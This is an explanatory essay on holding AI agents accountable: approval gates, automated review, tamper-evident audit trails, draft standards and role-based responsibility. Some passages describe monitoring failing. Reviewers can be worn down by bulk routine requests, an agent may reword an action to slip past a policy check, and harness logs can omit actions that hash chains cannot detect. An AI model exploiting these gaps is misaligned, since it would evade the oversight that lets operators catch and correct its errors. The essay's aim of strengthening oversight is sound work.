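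The safety driver in the 2018 crash that killed a pedestrian in Arizona held the position closest to that of someone who approves an agent's actions. Uber employed the driver to watch its self-driving car and take over in an emergency. The car's software misidentified the pedestrian, and Uber's system had disabled the automatic brakes that came with the vehicle. The driver may have been watching television on a phone. Within days, the local police chief suggested that Uber was probably not at fault and that the driver might face charges. It is hard to stay alert while watching a system that is nearly always right, and Elish questions whether Uber should have created such a job.

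These operators did make mistakes, and Elish does not deny it. Three accidents are also too few to show how common the pattern is. Elish discusses a counterexample in which the manufacturer was blamed, after its Therac-25 radiation machine gave several patients massive overdoses in the 1980s. The technicians had no way of knowing that the machine had malfunctioned, and the public heard about the accidents only after months of investigation. Elish concludes that operators are most at risk of blame straight after a highly publicised accident, before anyone has examined the rest of the system.

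Better approval records could make this problem worse or better. A cryptographic signature proves that the manager approved the $350 refund, which makes the manager easier to blame. But a guarded commit also preserves the evidence shown to the manager. If the customer's photographs never appeared on the screen, a bookkeeper could find that out and ask who designed the screen.

### Fewer reviews, better information and real power to refuse

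Supporters of approval can accept most of this evidence and reply that it condemns badly designed gates. One remedy is to ask less often. Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated a reviewer who catches every dangerous action up to a certain number of reviews and then tires:

catch rate = max(0.2, 1 − 0.02 × max(0, n − C))

Here n is the number of reviews so far and C is the number the reviewer can do before tiring. If C is 25, the catch rate falls to its minimum of 20% by the 65th review. With that reviewer and a test set of 125 actions, the safest policy sent 64% of actions for review and let 42% of the dangerous ones through, compared with 57% for a policy that sent every action. An attacker could exploit this fatigue by hiding one harmful request among dozens of routine ones. Turan assumed the fatigue curve and did not measure it on people, so the simulation shows only that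 more review can reduce safety if reviewers tire in roughly this way.

People have to review long-running agents less often. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* calls approval of each action "impossible by construction" when an agent plans and acts across a long task. A person can instead watch for exceptions, or set the agent's objectives and review its results as a whole. People may also pay more attention to larger decisions. Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans the agent presents, compared with 3% of its permission prompts. Part of that gap may exist because users reject safe plans they dislike.

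When people review fewer actions, something else has to handle the rest. One way is to sort actions by how much harm they could do and how easily they can be undone, and coding companies increasingly use an AI model as well. According to Gomes and McPeak's *Governing agent autonomy with Auto-review*, a small model at Cursor blocks about 4% of the actions it checks and gives the agent the reason, so the agent can often find a safer way. Only about 7% of chats interrupt the user. Anthropic's version did well against the paid testers, but in an earlier test it missed 17% of 52 dangerous actions that agents had attempted in real sessions. In most of the misses Anthropic examined, the model identified the danger but wrongly treated the user as having consented. Anthropic still advises people to review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

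Automated review also loses part of the appeal of approval, because no person has considered the actions that the model allows. If one of them causes harm, somebody must answer for choosing the model and accepting its error rate, much as a manager would answer for a refund cap or a pass mark in testing.

Standing rules that users write are a less promising way to reduce prompts. In Yan's experiment, one group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. They chose "ask" for 114 of 140 rules. When prompted, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on every action. Yan later recruited extra people for the rules group alone, so the comparison is not fully randomized. People in all the groups felt in control.

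Giving reviewers more information is the remedy with the best experimental support. Hossain and colleagues found that people approved 55.0% of forbidden actions with an ordinary prompt and 43.3% when it showed the exact details of the action. The rate fell to 32.5% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a full log, and to 24.2% when a statement of the combined consequence was added. In the invoice example, the reviewer would read that the attachment came from raw invoice rows and would go to the auditor. The last improvement is uncertain because the groups were small and the range of plausible values includes the possibility of no effect. Most of the total improvement came from showing people the exact details, the instructions and the log, which ordinary prompts often leave out.

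Software has to assemble that history, and it can make mistakes. The monitor that Hossain and colleagues built to produce such statements caught 89% of violations in a separate test. They suggest that the monitor block clear violations itself and send people the cases where evidence is missing, stating what is missing. In the shop, the software might reject a refund above the order's value but leave the manager to decide about a customer whose photographs failed to load.

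The manager also needs time, because more information takes longer to read. In the programming experiment, people who found defects typed for a smaller share of the session than those who missed them, which is consistent with careful reading. An employer who judged reviewers by how many requests they cleared would discourage them from reading carefully.

Reviewers also need real power to refuse. Elish notes that the Three Mile Island operators knew something was wrong but lacked the information or authority to correct it. Extra work can also deter reviewers from refusing. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment in which 2,784 people were less likely to correct an AI's mistakes when doing so took extra effort. If the shop's manager can approve a refund with one click but must write a paragraph to refuse it, more bad refunds will probably get through.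 The shop could make both equally easy and let the manager hold a refund until better evidence arrives, or pause the agent when it keeps making the same mistake. If the owner offers none of this and expects the manager to make 300 decisions a day, the owner should answer for the errors that get through.

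## The view that every action needs a record outsiders can check

Suppose the manager approves a $350 refund that turns out to be wrong, and then says the customer's photographs never loaded. The owner insists they did. A record from that morning could settle the argument if it shows what appeared on the manager's screen and neither of them could have changed it since. Supporters of record-keeping want evidence like this for every consequential action an agent takes, in a form that someone who trusts neither the agent nor the shop can check.

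People who hold this view do not reject caps or approval gates. Nian and colleagues point out that even when software blocks bad actions, people still need to know why it blocked one action, what happened after it allowed another, and who overrode it.

### Why accountability might require a record

Nian and colleagues start from what an auditor has to report at the end of an investigation. The verdict has five parts: the action, the context in which it happened, whether it complied with a stated policy, who was responsible, and what protects the evidence from tampering. Each part depends on a different condition:

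| Condition | Question about the refund | How the record can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Action recoverability | What did the agent do? | The log has "refund issued" but no amount |
| Lifecycle coverage | In what context? | The log omits an earlier attempt that the harness blocked |
| Policy checkability | Can anyone decide whether it followed the rules? | The log has no field for the approver |
| Responsibility attribution | Who was behind it? | The log names the agent but not the employee who instructed it |
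| Evidence integrity | Can anyone trust the record? | Staff can edit entries without leaving a trace |

Nian and colleagues hold that accountability requires auditability, because the verdict is incomplete or untrustworthy if any of the five conditions is missing. This is partly true by definition, since they count a system as accountable only if an auditor can reach the verdict from the record alone. In practice, the shop might learn a good deal from the customer's emails, a bank statement or the manager's memory. But those sources rarely show what the agent read or which version of the refund policy applied, and the agent cannot remember. The claim is therefore stronger for agents than for shop assistants. Nian and colleagues do not prove that the five conditions are sufficient, and they acknowledge that future kinds of agent may need others.

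They propose measures for each condition. For the first, coverage measures how many of the actions that matter appear in the log, and fidelity measures how much of the detail needed to reconstruct each logged action is in its entry. If the agent took five actions that matter and the log contains four, coverage is 80%. If each of those four entries has three of the six details needed, fidelity is 50%. A log that lists every tool call by name and nothing else has perfect coverage but almost no fidelity.

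Context needs to be measured separately because log entries can each be accurate and still mislead. An agent might try to send an email, trigger a policy check, change the text and get a person's approval for the new version. If the log contains only the final email, an auditor cannot tell an approved correction from a successful attempt to get around the check.

### How one missing field makes a rule uncheckable

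Checking the shop's rule that refunds above $200 need approval requires a record of each refund's amount, who approved it, and when it was approved and paid. Nian and colleagues prove that if checking a rule requires a certain field and no relevant entry contains it, nobody can determine from the record whether anyone broke the rule.

Suppose 400 of the shop's 10,000 refunds last month were above $200. The log has the order, amount, card and time of every payment, but not who approved it. No one can then tell from the log whether any of the 400 refunds followed the rule. Recording ten times as many events would not help if the new entries also left out the approver.

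Nian and colleagues admit that this is not a deep result, but it can help a shop plan its log before the agent starts work. The shop can list its rules, work out which facts are needed to check each one, and make sure the log has a place for them.

An action may have been approved even if the record contains no approval. Zhao (2026), in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents*, compares two cases. In the first, the list of approvals is complete and contains none for the action, so the action broke the rule requiring approval. In the second, the organisation lost an hour of the list when it moved its storage. The approval may have been in that hour, so whether the action broke the rule is "undecidable", and the loss is a separate failure of record-keeping.

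The result applies only to rules that software can check from recorded fields. A person would still have to look at the photographs to judge whether a refund was fair, because no recorded field can settle that.

### A sample audit trail

This is how a trail for the $350 refund might look. The names and numbers are invented.

| Entry | Time | Written by | Event |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10:02:11 | Help desk | Employee E7 tells the agent to settle the damage claim on order 4417 |
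| 2 | 10:02:12 | Harness | Run starts with model version 5.1, instructions version 14 and refund policy version 7 |
| 3 | 10:02:15 | Harness | Tool call: read order 4417. Result: one lamp, $350, paid by card |
| 4 | 10:02:20 | Harness | Tool call: open the customer's two photographs. Result: both loaded |
| 5 | 10:02:31 | Harness | Tool call: refund $350 to the card |
| 6 | 10:02:31 | Policy check | Blocked: policy version 7 requires approval above $200 |
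| 7 | 10:02:35 | Harness | Agent requests approval for a $350 refund on order 4417 |
| 8 | 10:42:03 | Approval system | Manager M2 approves the request in entry 7; screen displayed the order, the message and both photographs |
| 9 | 10:42:05 | Harness | Retry: refund $350 to the card, citing entry 8 |
| 10 | 10:42:05 | Policy check | Allowed |
| 11 | 10:42:08 | Payment company | $350 paid, reference P-8821 |

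Entry 8 would settle the argument about the photographs. Without it, the retry in entry 9 would look like an attempt to get past the block in entry 6. Kuehlewind and Birkholz would also give each entry an identifier for the whole run and a pointer to the entry that led to it, so that a bookkeeper could trace the payment back to the employee's instruction.

Entry 2 is easy to leave out because it records nothing a customer would notice. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, imagine a bank whose chatbot steers a customer towards an unsuitable mortgage. Months later, investigators need to know which version of the model was live, what settings and instructions it had, and who approved its release. In many organisations, they say, this information is scattered across tracking tools, configuration files and email threads.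 They propose recording approvals and waivers, with the reasons for them, in the same trail as the technical events. The shop could do this by recording who set the $200 limit and who signed off policy version 7. A bookkeeper who found that the limit was the real mistake would then have those names as well as the manager's.

Even a full list of tool calls leaves out some of what the harness does. When a model's input grows too long, the harness may replace the older part with a summary. *Securing and Auditing Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Shah and Kathrotia, 2026) cites tests in which such summaries kept an average of only 17% of the user's constraints. If the employee had told the agent to offer store credit first and the summary dropped that instruction, the tool calls would show a cash refund but not the reason for it.

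Shah and Kathrotia would therefore log every point at which the harness moves or rewrites information, including summaries, notes saved for later runs, and tasks passed to other agents. They tested this on 240 simulated runs, half of which contained a planted fault. A log of tool calls alone exposed 16.7% of the faults, while their fuller record exposed 98.3% and raised no false alarms. They chose kinds of fault that their record was designed to catch, so the gap would probably be smaller in ordinary use, but the experiment does show that some failures do not appear in a log of tool calls.

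### How a hash chain exposes changes

A trail is weak evidence if someone can edit it unnoticed. The usual protection is a hash chain, in which every entry gets a short code computed from its own content and the code before it:

h_i = H(e_i, h_(i−1))

Here e_i is the i-th entry, h_i is its code, and H is the hash function that computes it.

In a toy version, each refund's code is the remainder when the refund amount plus seven times the previous code is divided by 97. The first refund has no previous code, so its calculation uses zero instead.

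| Refund | Amount | Original code | Code if someone changes $150 to $100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $100 | 3 | 3 |
| 2 | $150 | 74 | 24 |
| 3 | $350 | 92 | 33 |

If someone changes the second refund to $100 and leaves the codes alone, a checker who repeats the calculation gets 24 where the log has 74. If the forger also replaces the 74 with 24, the third code no longer matches. To hide one change, the forger has to recompute every code from that entry on.

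The toy function is easy to cheat, because adding $97 to a refund leaves the code unchanged. Real systems use functions such as SHA-256, for which nobody knows a practical way to find two different entries with the same code. *aiAuthZ* (2026), a design for controlling what agents may do, includes a program that recalculates the chain from the beginning and reports the first break. The program distinguishes between gaps in the numbering, wrong links and altered entries.

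None of this stops someone who controls the whole log. The shop's administrator could change entry 9, recompute every later code in well under a second, and produce a valid chain. To detect that change, someone outside the shop has to hold something the administrator can't alter.

One solution is to send the latest code to someone outside the shop. If the shop emails it to its accountant every night, a rewritten log will no longer match it. A single code covers every earlier entry, and the accountant learns nothing about the customers from it. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) combines a local chain with regular commitments on a public blockchain, which nobody can secretly revise. Entries made since the last code was sent can still be changed undetected, so a shop worried about its administrator might send the code every hour.

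The other solution is a digital signature, which someone makes with a secret key and anyone can verify. It prevents the shop from rewriting the log undetected only if the shop does not hold the key, because a shop that signs its own log can also sign a rewritten version. But if the payment company signs entry 11, the shop cannot change $350 to $450 without invalidating the signature.

Nian and colleagues grade protection from 0 to 3: none, a log that only accepts new entries, a hash chain, and signatures. Aegis, the tool-call check they tested, reaches the top level. The scale is too simple in one respect, because it doesn't separately grade who holds the signing key or whether anyone outside has a copy of the log. They point out that signing an old log protects it only from then on, since someone may already have altered it.

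### Actions that never reach the log

An unbroken hash chain shows that nobody has altered a log's entries since the last outside copy, but it cannot show that every action has an entry. Zhao cites an experiment in which researchers planted 28 omissions and invented entries in a harness's log of itself. The hash chain flagged none of them, because the log was already false when the software computed the hashes. A log kept outside the harness flagged all 28.

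Zhao also gives a short proof that chaining or signing log entries cannot reveal an action left out of the log. Suppose the shop's log shows the same two approved refunds in each of two months. In the first month, those were the only refunds. In the second, the agent also paid a third without approval and left it out. A checker who sees only the log has the same evidence for both months, so they must give the same answer for both. "Every refund had approval" is true for the first month and false for the second, so the checker can safely say only that they cannot tell from the log.

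The checker needs a record of every action in question, written by someone other than the shop or its agent. For refunds, the payment company's statement already provides one. A bookkeeper can compare it with the trail, looking for payments with no entry and entries with no payment. A payment with no entry may not be the agent's, since a member of staff may have used the same account, but the bookkeeper can then investigate it. Other actions leave no such outside record. If the agent reads a customer's file and does nothing visible with it, the only second record may come from a database that the shop also runs.

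Disproving a claim about an agent takes much less evidence than supporting it. One authentic refund of $350 and a complete list of approvals that omits it are enough to refute the claim that a manager approves every refund above $200. To support the claim, the bookkeeper has to account for every refund above that amount.

Zhao would have whoever makes such a claim first state the policy and version, the actions and period covered, the records and who writes them, and what would make the claim true or false. The shop might say that, under policy version 7, a manager approved every refund above $200 that its agent issued in March, and that each approval came before payment and named the order and amount. It would cite the approval list and the payment company's statement as evidence. This claim is narrower than most companies' descriptions of their agents, but an outsider could check it.

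### How far current logs fall short

The best-known figures on current practice are less informative than they look. Nian and colleagues report that a scan of six open-source agent projects, including the coding agents OpenHands and SWE-agent, produced 617 security findings. The scanner rated 269 of them critical. About 64% concerned tools that accept whatever the model sends without checking it. Nian and colleagues reason that a system without basic security is unlikely to produce trustworthy records.

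The 617 findings are reasonable evidence of loose engineering but weak evidence about records, because the scan did not measure logging. A project could have carelessly built tools and an excellent audit trail, or the reverse. Nian and colleagues call the scan a proxy and acknowledge that it used their own scanner and left out commercial systems. Only 134 of the findings were in the scanner's highest confidence tier. When they later ran a newer version on another project, OpenClaw, an automatic sorting step classified 615 of 680 findings as probable false alarms, mostly because they reflected a deliberate design choice.

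Shah and Kathrotia describe more direct evidence, from a study that fed existing records of agent runs into software that checks rules about the order of events. The records rarely included approvals and never included timestamps. General rules still caught most of the attacks, but they flagged 29.3% of the harmless runs because the software could not tell an approved action from an unapproved one. These records came from research benchmarks. A working shop's systems would almost certainly record times, but the lack of approvals is more likely to carry over.

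Commercial monitoring products fill some of the gaps by helping developers follow an agent's steps and find bugs. However, *Agent Flight Recorder* notes that these products assume a cooperative operator. A customer in a dispute with the shop cannot assume that the operator will cooperate.

The standards that connect agents to tools don't require much record-keeping either. Many companies use the Model Context Protocol (MCP) to link agents to outside data and tools. In *The accountability gap in the standard powering enterprise AI agents* (2026), the software engineer Duraphe credits MCP with better control over which agents may connect to which systems, but criticises it for having no built-in standards for tracing and logging.

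The July 2026 release of the Model Context Protocol (MCP) standardised the names of the labels that carry a tracing identifier from one program to the next, so a company can follow a tool call through several systems. It also began to retire MCP's own logging feature in favour of OpenTelemetry, a general standard for tracing software. According to the proposal behind the naming rule, it applies only when a program passes an identifier on. MCP therefore helps companies connect the records they choose to keep, but it doesn't require a refund's record to include who approved it or the policy in force. Shah and Kathrotia find that OpenTelemetry's format for AI systems covers times and tool calls but not, for instance, how many times an agent has used one approval.

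This may not change soon. The Model Context Protocol's March 2026 roadmap listed audit trails among the problems that companies run into, but no working group for them existed yet. According to the protocol's August 2026 roadmap, most of the work for companies since then had gone into authorization. The new roadmap makes agent identity a priority, but audit trails are not among its five priority areas.

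### Draft standards for agent records

Engineers have proposed several record formats as Internet-Drafts through the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes many of the internet's technical standards. Anyone may submit an Internet-Draft, and it expires after six months unless its authors renew it. The IETF says to cite these drafts only as work in progress.

Kuehlewind and Birkholz propose that the user's software, the agent and any outside service each record its own part. Their four types of record cover conversations and approvals, actions, delegation to another agent, and changes in permission. In the sample trail, entry 3 is an action and entry 8 is a change in permission. A separate service stores the records, because an agent's record of itself is not proof to an outsider. The service can also register important records in a public log that issues receipts. Their draft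 does not solve the problem of an outside service refusing to keep records or of all the parties colluding.

Mih, Sato and colleagues (2026) build on that design in *Agent Accountability*. They want separate proofs of whether the agent had permission, which person authorised the exact action, what the agent did, and whether the software enforced its rules. Different organisations could supply these proofs and connect them through a hash of the action. They acknowledge that registration proves that a signed statement existed at a certain time, but not that the statement is true, that nothing is missing, or that no contradictory statement exists.

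*Signed Authorization-Evidence Records for WIMSE-Authorized AI Agent Actions* (Munoz, 2026) proposes a signed record of an agent's authorization. This draft supplements *AI Agent Authentication and Authorization* (Kasselman, Lombardo and colleagues, 2026), which has gone furthest in the IETF's process. A working group adopted the latter, and a new version called the AI Identity Management System replaced it in September.

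| Draft | Main subject | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Kuehlewind and Birkholz | Linked records from each party | Individual draft; May version expired in November 2026 |
| Munoz | Signed evidence of authorization | Individual draft |
| Mih and colleagues | Connecting separate proofs about one action | Individual draft |
| Kasselman and colleagues | Agents' identity and permissions | Replaced by a working-group draft |

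Adoption means that a working group has agreed to develop the text, which can still change or fail. Zhao reports that the adopted draft requires tamper-evident records, but that its seven minimum fields cover the action requested without details such as the recipient. The shop's log could then meet the minimum with an entry for "refund" that omitted the $350. However, under the draft, a click in the agent's own interface is not authorization by itself, which supports a separate approval system like the one that wrote entry 8.

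By September 2026, the international standard on logging for AI systems, ISO/IEC 24970, had reached its final draft, and a European standard was awaiting approval. Until such standards are final, a company that claims to follow a "standard" for agent audit trails may be following a proposal by a few engineers.

### Privacy and storage

A useful trail contains a lot of private information. The shop's trail would hold the customer's message, photographs that may show the inside of a home, and details of the purchase. Kuehlewind and Birkholz warn that a public register could expose such records to people who had no part in the conversation.

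They suggest registering only a hash and keeping the content under the shop's control. Registering a hash still reveals that something happened at a certain time. A plain hash can also reveal short or predictable content, because an outsider can hash every likely email address and look for a match. Shah and Kathrotia recommend keyed hashes for fixed identifiers, which nobody can test this way without the secret key.

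Customers may also ask the shop to delete their data, but the chain breaks whenever someone removes an entry. *aiAuthZ* handles this by encrypting the private content and computing the chain from a hash of it. The shop can later erase the encrypted content without breaking the chain, because the hash remains. After that, the bookkeeper can still confirm that a manager approved $350, but can no longer judge whether the lamp in the photographs was worth refunding. Nian and colleagues concede that they have not established which privacy techniques preserve enough detail for an audit.

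Storage is a smaller problem for most organisations. Shah and Kathrotia's records averaged 524 bytes. If the shop wrote 11 records for each of 10,000 refunds a month, it would need about 58 megabytes of storage for each month's records. Creating each record typically took less than a tenth of a millisecond.

Images need far more storage than text. Two photographs of 3 megabytes each for every refund would add 60 gigabytes a month. Agents that operate a computer through screenshots have the same problem, and they cannot fetch an old screen again once it has changed. For very large services, storing even text is a real expense. At half a megabyte per run, a million runs a day would produce about half a terabyte daily. Organisations can keep short entries for every action and full content only for those that could do serious harm.

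### Watching staff, and logs nobody reads

An audit trail also monitors the people who work with the agent. In the sample, manager M2 took 39 minutes to answer a request. An owner could use such figures to rank managers by speed, which would discourage careful reading. Kuehlewind and Birkholz raise a similar concern about users. The identifiers that connect records across companies also let a company track one person's activity, and ordinary tracing systems already support such profiling.

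Several measures reduce the problem. Zhao would keep only the fields that a rule needs, and limit both access to them and how long the organisation keeps them. A bookkeeper checking the approval rule needs to know who approved and when, but not how far the manager scrolled. Kuehlewind and Birkholz suggest using different identifiers for different services, or replacing the names of everyone involved with an opaque code when a record leaves the company. Inside the shop, the trail could use codes such as M2, and someone other than the owner could hold the list of names.

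These measures can't fully remove the conflict, because an entry that lets an outsider find the responsible manager also lets an employer monitor that manager. The shop would need a rule limiting how it uses the trail, and staff would need a way to enforce that rule. Staff might have less reason to object to the trail if it also covered the owner's decisions, such as setting the $200 limit.

A record also does little good if nobody reads it. Nian and colleagues measure the time between a violation and its discovery but leave it out of their definition of auditability, so a record that sits unread for a year can still count as fully auditable. If the agent overpays customers by $5,000 a month and the bookkeeper checks the record only at the end of the year, the bookkeeper may be able to explain the whole $60,000 loss but will be too late to prevent it.

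Software can do much of the reading. Each night, it could match the trail against the payment company's statement, check that every refund above $200 had an earlier approval, and send the exceptions to a person. This works only if the entries have the right fields. If missing approvals led the software to flag 29.3% of harmless refunds, as happened with the benchmark runs, the bookkeeper would get about 2,900 false alarms a month and would soon ignore them. Software also can't apply rules that depend on judgement. To find $150 refunds that should have been $100, the bookkeeper would have to check the photographs for a random sample of refunds.

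## The view that responsibility should be assigned by role in advance

The audit trail for the $350 refund records who was involved, but it can't establish which of them is responsible if the refund was wrong. Regulators and corporate governance teams tend to think the shop should decide this before the agent runs, when nobody yet knows what will go wrong or who will suffer from the decision.

### Why decide before a run

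Penalties do not deter an agent, as Kolt argues, so they have to reach people who can rewrite its instructions, lower its cap or change its provider. Those people have more reason to make these changes if they know in advance that they will be held responsible for the agent's mistakes.

Variation between runs strengthens the case for assigning responsibility in advance. When a shop assistant overpays a customer, the manager can start with the person who chose the amount. But no person chose the agent's $150 refund, and on most runs the agent would have paid $100. The author of the instructions can say they were clear, the manager can say $150 was below the approval threshold, and the provider can say its terms make the user responsible for the output. All three may be right. If the shop decided beforehand that one named employee answers for every refund below $200, it knows whom to ask even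 if nobody discovers why the agent paid $150.

Answering for a refund means explaining it and putting it right, and doesn't imply that the employee did anything wrong.

### Duties for the refund agent

Many companies already assign tasks with a chart that separates the people who do the work from the one person who is accountable for it. For the refund agent, the shop might draw up something like this:

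| Role | Who it is | Duties | Answers for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider | The company that supplies the model | Describe known weaknesses; give notice before changing the model | Whatever the contract and the law require |
| Deployer | The shop, as a company | Appoint the people below; give them time and authority | Every refund, towards customers |
| Owner of the agent | Head of customer service | Write the instructions; test the agent; set its limits; stop it if necessary | Refunds up to $200, and any failure that no other row covers |
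| Approver | The manager | Examine the evidence; approve or refuse | Refunds above $200, judged on what the screen displayed |
| Person who gave the instruction | An employee on the help desk | Name the right order; pass on what the customer said | Mistakes in the instruction |
| Internal auditor | The bookkeeper | Check a sample of refunds; report to the shop's proprietor | Missing a problem that the agreed checks should have found |

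The most important entry is the owner's duty to answer for any failure that no other row covers. Without it, the table would assign responsibility only when an investigation found a cause. Suppose the bookkeeper finds that a $150 refund should have been $100. If the help desk named the wrong order, the employee answers for the error. If the shop never wrote a rule for partly damaged goods, the owner answers for it. The owner also answers for it if the cause was a random draw that nobody can reconstruct, because the owner accepted a certain error rate when putting the agent into service.

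The table also splits responsibility for the $350 refund. If the photographs failed to load and the manager approved the payment anyway, the manager is responsible for that decision. If the screen showed another customer's photographs, the owner has to explain why. Limiting the approver's duty to the evidence shown on the screen is one protection against the moral crumple zone.

Such a table is fair only if each person has the power to carry out their duty. A head of customer service who cannot stop the agent, or who has no budget to test it, should not be made responsible for it. In a small business, one person may hold several of these roles. A bookkeeper who also wrote the refund rule would be checking their own work, so the shop might pay its outside accountant to examine the sample.

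### A new model, a new team and a second agent

If the provider replaces the model behind the agent, the owner's tests cover only the old model. The shop could require the owner to repeat the tests and sign off the new version, and to keep the old one running until then if the provider allows it. If the old version is gone and testing takes three days, the owner could lower the cap from $200 to $50 in the meantime. At 10,000 refunds a month, the agent would issue about 1,000 in three days, so the most it could pay out wrongly would fall from $200,000 to $50,000, though more refunds would go to the manager.

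A provider may change a model without notice. A shop that uses the model still answers to its customers, and its contract with the provider determines whether it can recover any money. Shops with little bargaining power may be unable to get a clause that lets them recover it, so their owners might run a few standard cases every morning to detect changes.

A handover between teams can leave the agent with no owner, or with two people who each think the other is in charge. Suppose customer service passes the agent to the finance team on June 1. A simple rule is that the old owner stays responsible until the new one signs for the current instructions, the limits, the latest test results, the known faults and the logins. If somebody discovers in July that a decision made in May was wrong, the old owner still has to explain the decision, and the new owner has to repair the agent. A manager who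 takes over a colleague's queue of requests waiting for approval should look at the evidence again, since the colleague may have opened a request without deciding it.

Responsibility is harder to assign when one agent delegates to another. The refund agent might send the customer's photographs to another company's damage-assessment agent, which estimates the damage at $150 when it was $100. The shop's owner chose to rely on that agent, so the owner is responsible for the refund within the shop, and the shop is responsible to the customer. The other company owes the shop whatever it promised in its contract. If responsibility moved with the work, the shop could escape its duties by adding another agent.

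The same rule must apply to authority. If the refund agent may pay up to $200 on an order and has already paid $150, any agent it calls may pay at most $50 more. The record must also identify the owner of each agent in the chain, and the shop should not let its agent delegate to one without an identifiable owner.

### What the EU AI Act requires

A shop can choose whether to adopt the arrangement in the table above. The European Union's AI Act makes some duties compulsory, but its detailed rules on logs, human oversight and deployers apply only to "high-risk" systems. These include systems that rank job applicants, assess a person's creditworthiness or decide on public benefits, as well as AI used as a safety component in certain regulated products. Refund agents are not on the list, but the rules are relevant here because they are the most developed legal attempt to divide duties by role.

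Article 12 requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its life, so that people can identify risks and monitor its operation. The article lists the fields a record must contain only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, where the log must include the period of each use and the identity of the people who verified the result. A log for a credit-scoring agent might therefore meet the general requirement and still omit a fact that an auditor needs.

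Article 14 requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. They must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of automation bias, override its output and stop it. Article 26 then gives the deployer a matching duty to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Under that article, naming an untrained manager who has no power to refuse would not be enough. The deployer must also:

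- follow the provider's instructions for use;
- monitor the system, and suspend it and tell the provider if it may present a serious risk;
- keep the logs under its control for at least six months, unless other law sets a different period.

Breaking these duties can lead to a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. The higher figure is the maximum for large companies and the lower one for small businesses.

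These duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment in force since July 2026, postponed them to December 2, 2027 for the listed uses, such as recruitment and credit, and to August 2, 2028 for AI in regulated products.

A company's role under the Act depends on what the company does, whatever its contracts call it. A shop that builds its own agent on a rented model and uses it under its own name can be both provider and deployer. The company that rents out the model has separate duties as the provider of a general-purpose model. A role can also change. Under Article 25, a shop that bought an agent for refunds and turned it into a tool for screening job applicants could become the provider of a high-risk system and take on the duties of one.

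A new EU directive on product liability applies whether or not a system is high-risk. It covers software placed on the market after December 9, 2026, and lets people claim compensation from the manufacturer of a defective product without proving negligence. They can claim for injury and for damage to private property or data, so the shop could not use the directive to recover money from overpaid refunds.

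### Standards and guidance

ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard from 2023, describes how an organisation should manage its use of AI. It requires top management to assign responsibilities and authorities for relevant roles and communicate them within the organisation. It also requires internal audits. An annex contains controls for recording events, letting staff report concerns, and dividing responsibilities between the organisation, its suppliers and its customers. An organisation may omit a control if it justifies doing so.

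No general law requires a shop to follow the standard, though a large customer might demand certification in a contract. Certification shows that an outside auditor found a working management system. The auditor does not check whether every refund was right, and a shop could meet the requirement to assign roles even if it assigned them badly.

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) takes a similar approach in its voluntary AI Risk Management Framework, also from 2023. Under the framework, organisations should document roles and lines of communication for managing AI risks, and their executives should take responsibility for decisions about those risks. In February 2026, NIST launched an initiative on standards for AI agents. Its cybersecurity centre also asked for comments on how companies should identify agents and authorise their actions, including how to link an agent's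 identity to that of a person who approves its actions. Such a link would help a company trace a payment made by an agent to the manager who approved it, but the company would still have to decide what the manager answers for.

Singapore's framework is the closest of these texts to the refund table. In it, IMDA tells organisations to divide duties among the leaders who set an agent's goals and permitted uses, the product team that builds and tests it, the security team and the users. It also covers outside companies, such as model developers and tool suppliers, and suggests using contracts to set out each one's responsibilities. The framework is guidance, so departing from it is not an offence in itself.

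Boards of directors also have a role. Guidance on agents from the Governance Institute of Australia (2026), a professional body for governance and risk managers, has a chapter on boards and a checklist organisations can use to assess whether they are ready.

| Text | Legal force | How it assigns responsibility |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Articles 12, 14 and 26 | Binding for high-risk systems, from December 2027 or August 2028 | Separate duties for provider and deployer |
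| ISO/IEC 42001 | Voluntary, unless a contract requires it | Management assigns roles; suppliers and customers included |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Voluntary | Organisation documents roles; executives own risk decisions |
| Singapore's framework for agents | Guidance | Leaders, product team, security team, users and outside suppliers |

A voluntary standard can still influence a legal dispute. A court deciding whether a shop took reasonable care may look at what careful companies normally do, and a published standard is evidence of that.

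### How much the provider should carry

The provider's entry in the refund table is the vaguest because the shop can decide what its own staff answer for but can't impose duties on a large technology company. In Britain, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), by Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, concludes that the law gives AI developers far too much freedom to pass liability to deployers, who are often less powerful and in a worse position to identify risks. It wants responsibility assigned to those best able to prevent harm. According to Rijo (2026), in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers*, the committee's 20 recommendations would place due diligence duties on developers as well as deployers.

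Other recent work identifies the same gap. In *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a second British committee, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, lists liability and redress among ten gaps in regulation. *When AI Agents Act, Who Answers?* (Rossini, 2026) finds that the gaps in legal liability for agents especially concern model developers.

The committee's principle is sensible, but with an agent, the responsible party depends on the type of failure. Only the provider can correct a model that often misreads photographs, and only the shop can write its missing rule on damaged goods or lower its cap. Making the provider pay for every wrong refund would give shops less reason to set careful limits, while making the shop pay for everything would give the provider less reason to fix faults that cost each customer a little. Dividing responsibility by type of failure keeps both incentives,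 but somebody then has to establish the cause, which is often difficult with agents. This difficulty is a good reason to add a default, such as making the deployer pay the customer first and recover the money from the provider later.

Australia is considering new rules too. A parliamentary committee that examined whether existing laws were adequate delivered its final report in November 2026, with more than 40 recommendations, none of which is law. They include a dedicated AI safety regulator and earlier consultation with workers before employers introduce AI tools, according to Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*. Jo Gaines, a regional manager at the software company Asana, welcomed the committee's call for a risk-based framework covering transparency, accountability and human oversight, according to the same publication's *Data, deepfakes and skills gaps*.

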